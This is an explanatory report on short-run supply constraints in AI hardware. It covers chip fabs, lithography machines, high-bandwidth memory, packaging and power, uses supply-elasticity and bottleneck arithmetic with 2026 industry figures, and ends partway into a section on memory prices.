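# How Fixed Is AI Hardware Supply in the Short Run? Chip Factories, Packaging, Power, and the Value of an Earlier Algorithm

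## What it means for AI hardware supply to be fixed in the short run

AI hardware is the physical equipment on which companies train and run AI models: specialized processors, the memory attached to them, the buildings that house them and the electricity that powers them. Hardware and algorithms, the methods by which a model learns and computes its answers, largely determine how fast AI develops. A researcher can start testing an idea for a new algorithm within a week. Building a new chip factory takes two to four years, and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

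Suppose an algorithmic idea turns up six months earlier than it otherwise would have, but the chips and power it needs come on a schedule set years before. The early arrival may change a great deal if the idea runs well on existing machines, but it may change nothing if the idea has to wait for new ones.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a rush for AI chips. Yet TSMC (the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all of them) and the major memory makers spent less on plant and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, as CNAS found from their accounts. Those budgets still limit the supply available to buyers in 2026. A fixed supply can still grow quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Supply is fixed in the sense that matters here if nobody can make it grow faster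 by offering more money.

### How far supply responds to price, and how soon

Economists measure this response with the supply elasticity:

supply elasticity = (percentage change in quantity supplied) ÷ (percentage change in price that caused it)

Suppose the price of AI chips rises by 50%, and over the next six months manufacturers make 5% more chips than they would have at the old price. The elasticity of supply is then 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1. Economists call supply inelastic when its elasticity is below 1, and at zero it does not respond to price at all. The comparison has to be with what manufacturers would have made at the old price, because AI chip output was going to rise steeply anyway. If a factory ordered in 2023 happens to open just as prices jump, its chips are not a response to the jump, and counting them as one would make the elasticity look far too high.

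An elasticity of 0.1 also means little without its time period, in this case six months. Macmillan's *The Elasticity of Supply*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of good Scotch whisky, which spends ten years or more in the barrel, so a higher price today cannot bring more of it to market for at least a decade. The elasticity of aged whisky is about zero over one year but could be large over twenty.

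Another textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Elasticity of Supply*, divides the time after a price change into three periods, which fit AI chips fairly well. In the "market period", the quantity on sale is already fixed and only the price can change. The rental market was in roughly this position in early 2026. The hourly rental price of an AI processor rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while buyers kept complaining that they could not get enough. In the short run, firms can produce more from their existing plants by running machines above their planned rate or switching a line from one product to another. In the long run, they can build new plants.

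For AI hardware, the short run is the period before any newly ordered factory, power plant or grid line can add output. It lasts from a few months to about three years, depending on the part of the supply chain. A 50% price rise might yield 5% more chips in six months but 60% more after five years, which would raise the supply elasticity from 0.1 to 1.2.

Even in the long run, supply may respond little to a price rise if producers expect it to be temporary. A manufacturer that orders a factory is betting that prices will still be high when it opens, and chipmakers have been wrong about this before. CNAS recounts that after the pandemic shortages they expanded to meet orders that turned out to be partly double bookings.

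### From blank wafer to running cluster

Elasticity also depends on how easily producers can get their inputs, which Macmillan's *The Price Elasticity of Supply* treats as the main determinant. An AI cluster needs many inputs, and most come from very few companies. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the supply chain from chip design to the power supply.

Manufacturing an AI chip begins with a blank wafer, a disc of silicon twelve inches across. A leading-edge fab (a factory for the most advanced chips) prints circuits on the wafer using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. For AI chips, the fab is almost always one of TSMC's. Each finished wafer yields dozens of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, stacked memory chips that feed data to the logic die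 quickly enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging then joins the logic and the memory on one silicon base. Virtually all high-end AI chips use TSMC's version, CoWoS.

Server makers then mount the packaged chips on boards and wire them into racks with networking and cooling equipment. A data-center building houses the racks and removes their heat. Its power comes from the grid or from on-site generators. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments. A million chips therefore need about two gigawatts.

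Even when every plant has spare capacity, a chip takes roughly four to seven months to get from the fab into a running machine. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before. Installation adds to this. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get delivered hardware into paying use, though by late that year it had cut this to weeks. A six-month head start is therefore about as long as one pass through the supply chain.

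### Why the scarcest link sets the total

No quantity of extra memory makes up for a missing logic die, and neither is of any use in a building without electricity. Economists call such inputs complements. In the strict case, where each chip needs a set amount of everything, the number of chips that can run is

N = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

where x is the available supply of each input and a is the amount of that input that one chip requires. Each fraction gives the number of chips that one input could support if all the others were plentiful. The smallest fraction is the binding constraint. Here is an invented quarter:

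| Link | Chips it could support |
|---|---|
| Logic dies | 1.3 million |
| High-bandwidth memory | 1.0 million |
| Advanced packaging | 1.1 million |
| Server assembly | 1.5 million |
| Data-center space | 1.4 million |
| Power | 1.2 million |

Suppose there is enough memory for 1.0 million new chips, enough packaging for 1.1 million, and enough power for 1.2 million. The industry can then run only 1.0 million. Raising packaging capacity by 30% doesn't change that total, and raising memory supply by 30% increases it by only 10%, because packaging then limits it to 1.1 million. Reaching 1.2 million requires more memory and more packaging, and going beyond that also requires more power. For small changes, the supply of running chips is therefore only as elastic as the supply of the scarcest input. When several inputs are nearly equally scarce, a large expansion of just one adds few running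 chips.

This also makes price a poor guide to what is limiting output. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu 2026), an economics paper on the concentration of AI's supply chain, distinguishes two ways a scarce input can do damage. The first is by raising costs. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. Chips contain tiny amounts of the metal gallium, for example. If gallium were a thousandth of a chip's cost, its price could rise tenfold and the chip would cost less than 1% more. The second is by limiting quantity. If the chipmaker cannot get any gallium, it cannot make the chip, however much the customer would pay. Short-run shortages of AI hardware are often of this second kind, because buyers have the money but the extra units do not exist yet.

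The minimum rule is a simplification that holds best for a given chip design over a few months. Designers can change what goes into a chip, for instance by using less memory, but the new design also has to go through the supply chain. The links also affect one another through orders. CNAS describes how a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, since it could not switch them on, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. A shortage at one link can therefore help cause a shortage at another a few years later, when the first may have cleared. According to CNAS, the scarcest link for most companies was power in 2024 and 2025, and it shifted to chip manufacturing in 2026.

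### Chips already running and chips still to come

Everything so far concerns the flow of new chips each quarter. The installed stock, all the AI chips already running, is much larger than any one quarter's flow, and it is the hardware available to run a new algorithm on the day it appears.

To add up different kinds of chip, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, and multiplies by the number of chips. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, chip designers had sold around 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, of which between 12 and 16 million were probably running, depending on whether a chip takes two quarters or one to enter service after it is sold. These estimates imply sales of about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of the year.

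Now go back to the price rise that brings out 5% more chips. At 4 million a quarter, 5% more over six months is 0.4 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of a running stock of 16 million. The schedule itself does far more. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. A stock that triples in a year grows by about 73% in six months, and it does so whether or not anybody raises their bid. (Retirements hardly matter in this arithmetic, because growth has been so fast that chips from the last two years make up most of the stock.)

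Computing power can also grow faster than the number of chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, rose by about 65% in number and doubled in computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The newer chips were more powerful. But chip design also follows a timetable, and a sudden rise in price does little to speed it up.

The total stock of chips is fixed on any given day, but its owners can quickly move chips from one job to another. This difference from the flow matters a lot for early ideas, because a laboratory that wants to try something new can take chips from an older project or from serving customers without waiting for a fab. The laboratory gives up whatever those chips would otherwise have done.

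### A bigger share of the same total

AI companies can also get more wafers from factories whose total output is unchanged by taking them from other buyers, and for several years they relied heavily on this. World shipments of silicon wafers rose by only about 5.4% in 2025, according to Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components imply that world output of advanced wafers, those at 3 to 5 nanometers, rose 30%, from about 840,000 in the last quarter of 2024 to about 1.09 million a year later. That is still far less than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in new AI computing. Better chips made up part of the difference, and AI chip designers made up another part by outbidding phone makers and others for production slots.

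How long this can go on depends on the share of supply that AI already uses. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic output. Without any new factories, AI's supply of logic could in principle grow eightfold, while its supply of packaging could grow by only about a tenth. So even when the total output of both is fixed, an AI company can face a much more elastic supply of logic than of packaging. How elastic the logic supply is depends partly on how many phones other people will give up.

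The eightfold figure is much too high as a forecast. It combines several generations of factory, but AI chips are concentrated on particular production lines. It also leaves out the networking chips and ordinary processors that AI data centers need, which are made from advanced wafers too. Long-term contracts already commit so much of the capacity that CNAS describes additional output as unavailable at any price.

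Companies also reallocate capacity among AI chips. When uncertainty over export rules held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity it had reserved for the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin, so TSMC did not have to add any. American customers had already ordered Vera Rubin chips.

A single AI developer can still grow considerably at others' expense. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's running AI computing at the end of 2025. In a deliberately simple case from Epoch AI, the two start at 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Their growth has to slow to roughly the pace of the world's total supply well before their share reaches 100%.

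## Making more leading-edge logic chips

More leading-edge logic chips can come from new fabs or existing ones. A new fab eventually adds far more output, but none for the first couple of years. An existing fab can increase output within months, but only by a limited amount, and AI companies have already used much of that extra capacity.

This section is mostly about N3, TSMC's 3-nanometer process generation. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, the main AI processors are all moving to N3 in 2026, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's seventh-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium3. Until then, most N3 wafers had gone into phones and personal computers. After smaller budgets in 2023 and 2024, TSMC did not have enough capacity to supply both these devices and the AI processors.

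### From an empty site to a full fab

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and one to two more years to ramp up to its planned output, or three to five years in all. Wei had some reason to make the business sound slow, since he was partly answering a question about a would-be competitor. But he gave the same two to three years when an analyst asked when TSMC's own supply would catch up with demand, which meant admitting that TSMC couldn't catch up quickly.

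To build a new chip factory, or fab, a chipmaker first needs land, permits, and supplies of water and power. Builders then put up the shell and, inside it, the cleanroom, the filtered space where the machines stand. Exyte, an engineering firm that builds fabs, estimates that building one takes about 19 months in Taiwan and about 38 in the United States, partly because American permits take longer. TSMC saves time by building next to its existing fabs, where it already has utilities, suppliers and staff.

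A new region has none of that. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report with a transcript of TSMC's October 2026 call, quotes Wei as confirming that TSMC had sent a team to assess Texas as a location. If construction there began at the start of 2027 and took Exyte's 38 months, the fab would be ready in early 2030, and production would still have to ramp up.

The chipmaker orders its machines while the building goes up, because the machines also take a long time to make. Once the cleanroom is ready, engineers install the machines and connect them to power, gases and vacuum lines. Then, during qualification, the engineers run test wafers until the new line produces chips as good as those from an established one, and customers check that their own designs work.

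TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows how long the steps after construction can take. The building was already complete in April 2026, but in October workers were still moving machines in and installing them, and TSMC expected volume production to begin in the third quarter of 2027. Getting from a finished building to volume production would therefore take more than fourteen months, and output would still have to ramp up from there.

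At first, many of the dies on each wafer are defective. Engineers raise the yield, the share of dies that work, by finding and removing causes of failure one by one. They cannot speed this up much, because a leading-edge wafer spends roughly three to four months in the fab while machines build up its circuits layer by layer. TSMC held 82 days' worth of inventory at the end of September 2026, according to 张, which is consistent with that estimate, since much of the inventory was presumably unfinished wafers. An engineer who changes an early step may have to wait months to see the full effect on working chips. Tests on part of the sequence give quicker answers, but only three or four complete rounds of trial and correction fit in a year.

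TSMC's newest process, N2, shows how slowly a ramp can begin. It entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025. It brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and 8% in the third. Another N3 fab should ramp faster because its engineers can copy a process that already works. Wei estimated that it takes five to seven years to develop a new process such as A14, the generation after N2, build capacity for it and reach high volume.

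### What money and urgency changed in 2026

TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches the planned capacity, but it made an exception for N3. In April 2026 Wei set out a plan for three more N3 fabs, and in October he added a fourth.

| N3 fab | When TSMC set out the plan | Start of volume production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first addition | April 2026 | First half of 2027 | 9–14 months |
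| Arizona, second fab | April 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | 15–17 months |
| Japan, second fab | April 2026 | 2028 | 21–32 months |
| Tainan, second addition | October 2026 | First half of 2028 | 15–20 months |

The first Tainan fab cannot have been a response to the demand of spring 2026. Even with Exyte's 19-month build time, builders must have started by some point between June and November 2025, five to ten months before Wei's announcement. In Japan, TSMC decided to make 3-nanometer chips at a second fab it had already planned, which changed what that fab will produce but did not add another fab.

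The second Tainan addition is the expansion most likely to have been prompted by demand in 2026. Fifteen to twenty months is just about enough time to build a fab from scratch at the usual Taiwanese pace, on a site beside working fabs, if the machines arrive on time. But TSMC had probably done some of the preparation before it announced the decision. Either way, the first wafers come in 2028.

The clearest case of TSMC bringing a date forward is a fab in Arizona. In April TSMC expected production there to start in the second half of 2027, and by October it expected the third quarter, which Wei described as slightly earlier than planned. Production therefore moved forward only a little after six months of very strong demand, even though the building was already finished. TSMC had announced the fab in December 2022 with production planned for 2026, then by April 2024 had delayed it to 2028.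 Compared with the 2028 date, the gain is larger, between three and eighteen months, but production is still expected later than TSMC first planned.

In January, TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion on plant and equipment in 2026. In July, it raised this to $60–64 billion, a 15% increase at the midpoint. Wei gave demand as the main reason and inflation in tool prices as the second. He did not say how much of the increase inflation accounted for, but that part buys no additional wafers. As economists would expect when supply is inelastic, some of the extra money raises prices instead of quantities.

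Much of the larger budget was also still unspent in October. TSMC's capital spending was $11.1 billion, $15.7 billion and $13.8 billion in the first three quarters, or $40.6 billion in total. To reach even $60 billion, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, about 24% more than in the second, its highest so far that year. Machines that arrive in the fourth quarter will produce their first salable wafers in 2027 at the earliest.

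Larger announced expansions are even further off. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, for four or more fabs including packaging plants. When two analysts asked for a timetable, Wei replied that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market.

TSMC is also wary of building everything its customers ask for. Wei said he believes each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is aggressive and the forecasts add up to too much. That caution is understandable after the double bookings of the pandemic years. 张 reports that TSMC now sends its own people to check how far along American data centers are and whether they have power.

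TSMC also keeps wafer prices below what buyers would pay and allocates its wafers among customers. Wei joked in July that he would like to raise prices four- or fivefold, but said that customers couldn't survive it. An AI company with plenty of money therefore can't simply outbid the others for wafers, and wafer prices understate how scarce they are.

In October, TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide. At a symposium earlier in the year, it had shown N2 capacity growing by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and combined N3 and N5 capacity growing by about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. By July, it was planning for more than that. Total supply is growing quickly, but most of the growth planned for 2027 comes from decisions TSMC made in 2025 or earlier.

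### The limit on lithography machines

A cleanroom can't produce chips without machines, and every leading-edge fab depends on ASML for the ones that print the finest circuit patterns. These extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use light of a very short wavelength. Most are the standard type, called low-NA. A newer type, High-NA, prints finer detail and costs more.

MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expected to ship at least 60 low-NA machines in 2026. Three months later, ASML (2026) raised the figure to around 65. Intense demand and a lot of work to increase output had added about five machines, or 8%, to the year's plan. ASML also planned 30% more capacity for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* calculates that this would allow 85 machines in 2027 and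 110 in 2028, if ASML goes ahead with both expansions.

EUV supply is fairly hard to increase within a year but much less so over two or three, as the rise from 65 to 110 in two years shows. In October, ASML said that its planned capacity would still fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking into a further expansion (Nordqvist 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Some customers were already ordering machines for 2028.

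Even TSMC, ASML's largest customer, may not get as many EUV machines as it needs. Lapedus (2026), in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an estimate by Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, that TSMC could secure 38 of 88 EUV machines in 2027 but needs about 45.

Suppose, in round numbers, that each wafer needs 20 passes through an EUV machine and each machine can do 2,500 passes a day. One machine then supports 125 wafers a day, or about 3,750 a month. The seven missing machines would support about 26,000 a month, enough for a sizable fab. The true figures vary with the process and the machine, and Sankar's estimate of TSMC's need is also approximate.

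Older lithography machines matter too, because EUV prints only the most demanding layers. ASML expected weak demand in 2025 for its immersion machines, which print many of the other layers. Demand turned out to be strong, but ASML started 2026 slowly and had to speed production up again. It planned to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, roughly as many as the year before. A toolmaker's wrong forecast can therefore limit how many machines its customers get a year later, even if they need them urgently.

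TSMC's own statements about equipment became more guarded during the year. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company saw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans because it works with toolmakers well in advance. Later in the same call, however, Wei said that machines for testing chips were in short supply and that TSMC sometimes had to put more money into whichever tools were holding it up. In October Huang described the same cooperation with toolmakers but said equipment supply was tight. Huang's two statements can both be true, because TSMC has reserved machines for the fabs it planned early and runs into the shortage when it tries to build more. The October statement is therefore more useful for judging how supply responds to a surprise.

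### More wafers from existing fabs

Because new buildings take so long, TSMC has also been trying to make more N3 wafers in its existing ones. It is converting N5 machines to N3 work in Tainan, getting more wafers out of each line, and sharing capacity among its N7, N5 and N3 lines. These measures work sooner because they don't require a new cleanroom. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC can't simply add N3 machines because it lacks cleanroom space. They expected this shortage to keep supply below demand for two years from March 2026.

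N5 and N3 lines use many of the same kinds of machine, so TSMC can convert an N5 line to N3 by replacing some machines and requalifying the line. But each N3 wafer the line then makes takes the place of an N5 wafer. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin in 2026, use a version of N5. A conversion can therefore replace Blackwell wafers with Rubin wafers, in which case AI companies get better chips but no additional wafers.

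N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, while N5's fell from 36% to 28%. TSMC's total revenue grew from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same proportion of total revenue in both quarters, N3 revenue rose by about 70% and N5 revenue stayed almost flat. None of the additional N3 fabs had opened. The 70% is an upper bound on any short-run response, and probably a very loose one, because it also includes price changes and revenue from machines that TSMC had ordered long before.

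A fab can increase output even faster by running its lines above their rated capacity. The rating allows for maintenance, breakdowns and test runs, so a fab that spends less time on these can start more wafers than its rating implies. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 to run at over 100% of its rated capacity in the second half of 2026. The gain is useful but small, and TSMC can't repeat it when demand next surges if its lines are already running at their maximum.

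TSMC also sends wafers to other fabs for some of their steps. A chip's finest layers need the N3 line's best machines, but older machines elsewhere can handle some of the coarser layers. Each step moved to another fab frees time on the N3 line. This can raise output only until the N3 line's most heavily used machines are full of work that no other fab can do.

Old buildings are another source of space. TSMC is closing two fabs that process smaller wafers and plans to use the room to support leading-edge production. According to Sankar's note, as quoted by Lapedus, TSMC is also converting part of a 28-nanometer fab in Taiwan to 3-nanometer work. Reusing a building saves the time needed to put up a shell, but the company still has to buy, install and qualify new machines.

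### Taking wafers from phones

Smartphones account for the largest pool of N3 wafers that AI companies could take over without new capacity. Chiam and colleagues estimated the smartphone industry's N3 wafers in 2026 at 437,000 and calculated what moving wafers to AI chips would yield.

| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin processors | Or extra TPU v7 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
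| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The last two columns are alternatives, since a wafer can only be used once. In the 25% case, each wafer gives about six Rubin processors or fourteen TPUs. The Rubin figure is low for a wafer that holds dozens of dies because each processor contains two very large dies, and perhaps also because the estimate allows for the N3 wafers used in its companion CPUs and network chips. The extra processors would also need more memory and packaging.

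Chiam and colleagues thought that phone makers might give up some wafers voluntarily. Expensive memory was raising phone prices, and the analysts saw signs that phone sales would fall by a low double-digit percentage in 2026 instead of growing slightly. But a slump in cheap phones frees few N3 wafers, because N3 chips go mainly into expensive phones. In April Wei said that the market for cheaper phones and computers had softened while high-end smartphones continued to do better.

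Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, counting the CPUs and network chips in AI data centers, and projected 86% for 2027. As AI's share grows, the remaining pool shrinks in comparison with what AI already uses. If AI has a share s of the wafers and takes a fraction r of everyone else's, then

percentage increase in AI wafers = 100 × r × (1 − s) ÷ s

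In 2026, when AI's share of N3 wafers (s) is about 0.6, moving a quarter of the other wafers to AI would give it about 17% more N3 wafers. In 2027, when s is 0.86, the same move would add only 4%. Moving all the other wafers to AI would add about 67% in 2026 but 16% in 2027.

The move from 60% to 86% would give AI 43% more N3 wafers even if TSMC's total N3 output did not grow. But AI companies can't repeat that gain, because going from 86% to 100% would add only 16%. From then on, AI's supply of N3 wafers can grow only about as fast as TSMC adds N3 capacity.

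This forecast depends on what phone makers and TSMC decide. Some phone chips are moving to N2 anyway, and the shortage of N3 is probably speeding up the move. N2 may then give AI companies another source of capacity, since phones are among its first big users and TSMC expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. AMD is already using N2 for part of its MI400. But an AI company has to adapt an N3 design to the new process before an N2 line can make it, which takes far longer than moving an order.

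It is also unclear how freely TSMC will shift wafers between customers. Chiam and colleagues call the company a kingmaker and write that AI customers are getting clear priority over consumer electronics, but Wei told analysts in April that TSMC doesn't play favorites. The revenue figures fit Chiam and colleagues' account somewhat better. High-performance computing, which includes AI, rose from 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 68% in the third, while smartphones fell from 26% to 21%. Smartphone revenue still grew by 10% in the third quarter, so AI has not pushed phone makers out.

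Some of AI's share goes to ordinary CPUs, which AI agents need in large numbers and which use the same leading-edge processes as AI processors like Rubin. In July TSMC said it was working with customers to balance wafers between the two. A developer that wants more of both gains nothing overall when wafers move from one to the other.

### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

TSMC's only competitors in leading-edge logic are Samsung and Intel, and both are attracting customers who can't get enough chips from TSMC. Tesla has given Samsung part of its AI5 and AI6 chip programs, with TSMC making the rest. Samsung also makes Nvidia's LPU, a chip for running AI models, which Nvidia gained through an acquisition. Intel has US government backing, which may attract American companies that want political goodwill.

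Samsung's and Intel's new fabs are years behind schedule. Samsung announced a plant in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024, but later postponed the start to 2026. Ramping up takes another one to two years, so the plant could realistically reach large volumes in 2027 or 2028. Intel said in early 2025 that the first fab at its new site in Ohio would begin operating in 2030 or 2031, about five years later than originally planned. Both companies had trouble finding enough customers, so the shortage of 2026 could shorten the remaining delays.

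Intel could help sooner by making more of its own chips in its own fabs. Chiam and colleagues list Intel among the customers for N3 wafers, which it uses for personal computer processors. Moving any of those processors to Intel's fabs would free N3 wafers for other customers.

An AI company can't switch chip manufacturers quickly, because each manufacturer's process has its own design rules. Engineers have to rework the chip, make test versions and fix the faults. Wei estimated that it takes about five years to learn a technology, test it, prepare capacity and ramp up production. At that pace, a customer who chose Intel or Samsung in 2026 would reach volume production in about 2031.

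Wei is talking about his competitors here, and five years is probably too long for a chip that moves to a fab already in production, since nobody has to build the fab. Two to three years seems a fair guess, which would mean 2028 or 2029. Tesla's chips and Nvidia's LPU can come sooner because work on them began earlier.

Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, is further from production. On Wei's timetable, a fab begun in mid-2026 would be complete between mid-2028 and mid-2029 and reach full output between mid-2029 and mid-2031. Exyte's figure for American fabs puts completion in the second half of 2029. A newcomer would also need a working process and engineers who know how to run it.

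In October Wei said that TSMC was discussing with Terafab whether TSMC could use the project's capacity, on condition that TSMC operates the factory. That would give TSMC more space and spare Terafab from developing its own process. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites people in the supply chain who said that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly on that call. Its condition for Terafab fits that account. If the two sides agree, Terafab would be more a part of TSMC's expansion than a rival to it.

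All these factories also need machines from ASML. Sankar estimates that 50 of the 88 EUV machines expected in 2027 will go to companies other than TSMC, and memory makers need some of those. Intel may compete a little less for the standard machines if it uses High-NA ones for part of its production, which TSMC does not plan to do until 2030. Otherwise, until ASML can build more EUV machines, each extra one that goes to Samsung, Intel or Terafab leaves one fewer for other buyers.

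## High-bandwidth memory

Memory makers produce DRAM, which holds the data a computer is currently using, both in its ordinary form and stacked as HBM. They compete with TSMC for EUV machines, and in 2026 they were also short of cleanroom space.

Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM made up about 9% of demand for DRAM bits in 2026. But a bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, so meeting that demand required roughly a quarter of DRAM wafers. HBM is also most of the cost of making an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending on AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13–14%.

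### Building a stack

An HBM die starts out like any other memory die, on a wafer in a DRAM fab. Engineers then etch narrow holes through the silicon and fill them with metal so that signals can travel vertically through the finished stack. They grind the wafer until it is thinner than a human hair, cut it into dies, and stack eight or twelve of them on a base die, which passes data between the memory and the processor.

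The vertical connections and the circuits for moving so much data at once take up space on every die, which is partly why HBM needs about three times the wafer area. Makers also lose more dies, because one bad die can ruin a whole stack. If each die has a 2% chance of failing during stacking, independently of the others, 78% of twelve-die stacks (0.98¹²) will work, compared with 85% of eight-die stacks.

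Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four as makers moved to HBM4, which entered mass production in 2026, and to rise further in 2027. Nvidia wanted HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, but makers had trouble reaching that speed with acceptable yields.

Newer processors also need more memory. Rubin carries 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell processors, and Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to carry about four times as much as Rubin. HBM output therefore has to grow considerably just to supply the same number of processors.

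SK Hynix managers said on the company's October 2026 earnings call that some customers were considering stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve, according to a Chinese report that includes a transcript (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). A maker can build 100 twelve-die stacks or 150 eight-die stacks from 1,200 dies. The smaller stacks let customers equip more processors from the same wafers, although each processor gets less memory unless the dies are denser. The maker also needs 50% more base dies and has to assemble 50% more stacks.

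### Three makers and orders a year ahead

A customer can't switch between SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron at short notice, because it has to certify each maker's stacks for each new processor. Nvidia certified all three makers for HBM4 in June 2026. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports early estimates that gave SK Hynix 60–70% of the orders for the Rubin generation and Samsung 20–30%, and argues that certification had replaced capacity as the bottleneck. Certification helps explain which maker gets the orders but not the overall shortage, since SK Hynix, with the largest share, said in October that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply.

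Makers and customers negotiate HBM volumes and prices about a year ahead. SK Hynix had settled its 2026 supply by October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). By October 2026 it had also settled its 2027 supply. Samsung had sold its 2027 HBM too, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Faisal's *AI Ate the Memory Market* (2026). If an AI company finds in early 2027 that a new algorithm needs far more HBM, other customers will already have a claim on that year's output.

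Many customers have also signed contracts that run for about five years. By October 2026, SK Hynix had such contracts with 14 customers, up from about ten in July, and they covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, counting deals still under negotiation. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes the same shift across the industry.

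### New plants and what money can speed up

SK Hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju, South Korea, is the main source of new HBM in 2026. In October 2025 the company expected to finish construction by the end of that year, at a cost of more than 20 trillion won (about $15 billion), according to the market research firm TrendForce. It then started mass production earlier than planned and expected to reach full output by the end of 2026. Even on this faster schedule, M15X would still take about a year to go from a finished building to full output.

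SK Hynix plans to open the first cleanroom of its next plant, at Yongin, in early 2027 and then ramp up quickly. In November 2025 Samsung said a fifth production line at its Pyeongtaek site would start in 2028. A month later Micron said it expected the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in mid-2027. Samsung and Micron made these plans before most of the price rise of 2026. Counterpoint, another market research firm, expects the industry's main new fabs to begin production only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

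SK Hynix is not short of money. According to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, the company planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, and to return 100 trillion won to shareholders. In July it had put its 2026 investment in the high 40 trillions. It therefore planned to return about twice as much as it invested, during the worst memory shortage in decades.

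SK Hynix is also deliberately limiting how fast it adds capacity. It told investors that it would bring forward construction of its new buildings but open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines as demand required (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). A maker with an empty building can respond much sooner to the next surge in demand, but SK Hynix will probably have less capacity in 2027 and 2028 than it could have built.

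Customers have been paying deposits with their long-term contracts. The deposits make it less risky for a memory maker to order a new cleanroom, because it will have a committed buyer when the plant opens, but they don't provide cleanroom space immediately. They should therefore add more supply after 2028 than before it.

A customer could go further and pay for a whole production line, or buy a memory maker an EUV machine. The money would help a maker that couldn't otherwise afford the equipment, but SK Hynix can. ASML's machines are also already scarce, so this one would probably come out of another chipmaker's allocation, and the memory maker would need cleanroom space for it.

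### The price surge as a test of supply

Memory is the best available test of how AI hardware supply responds to price, because memory makers let their prices rise while TSMC keeps its wafer prices down. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the ordinary DRAM in servers and PCs, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, an increase of about 450%.

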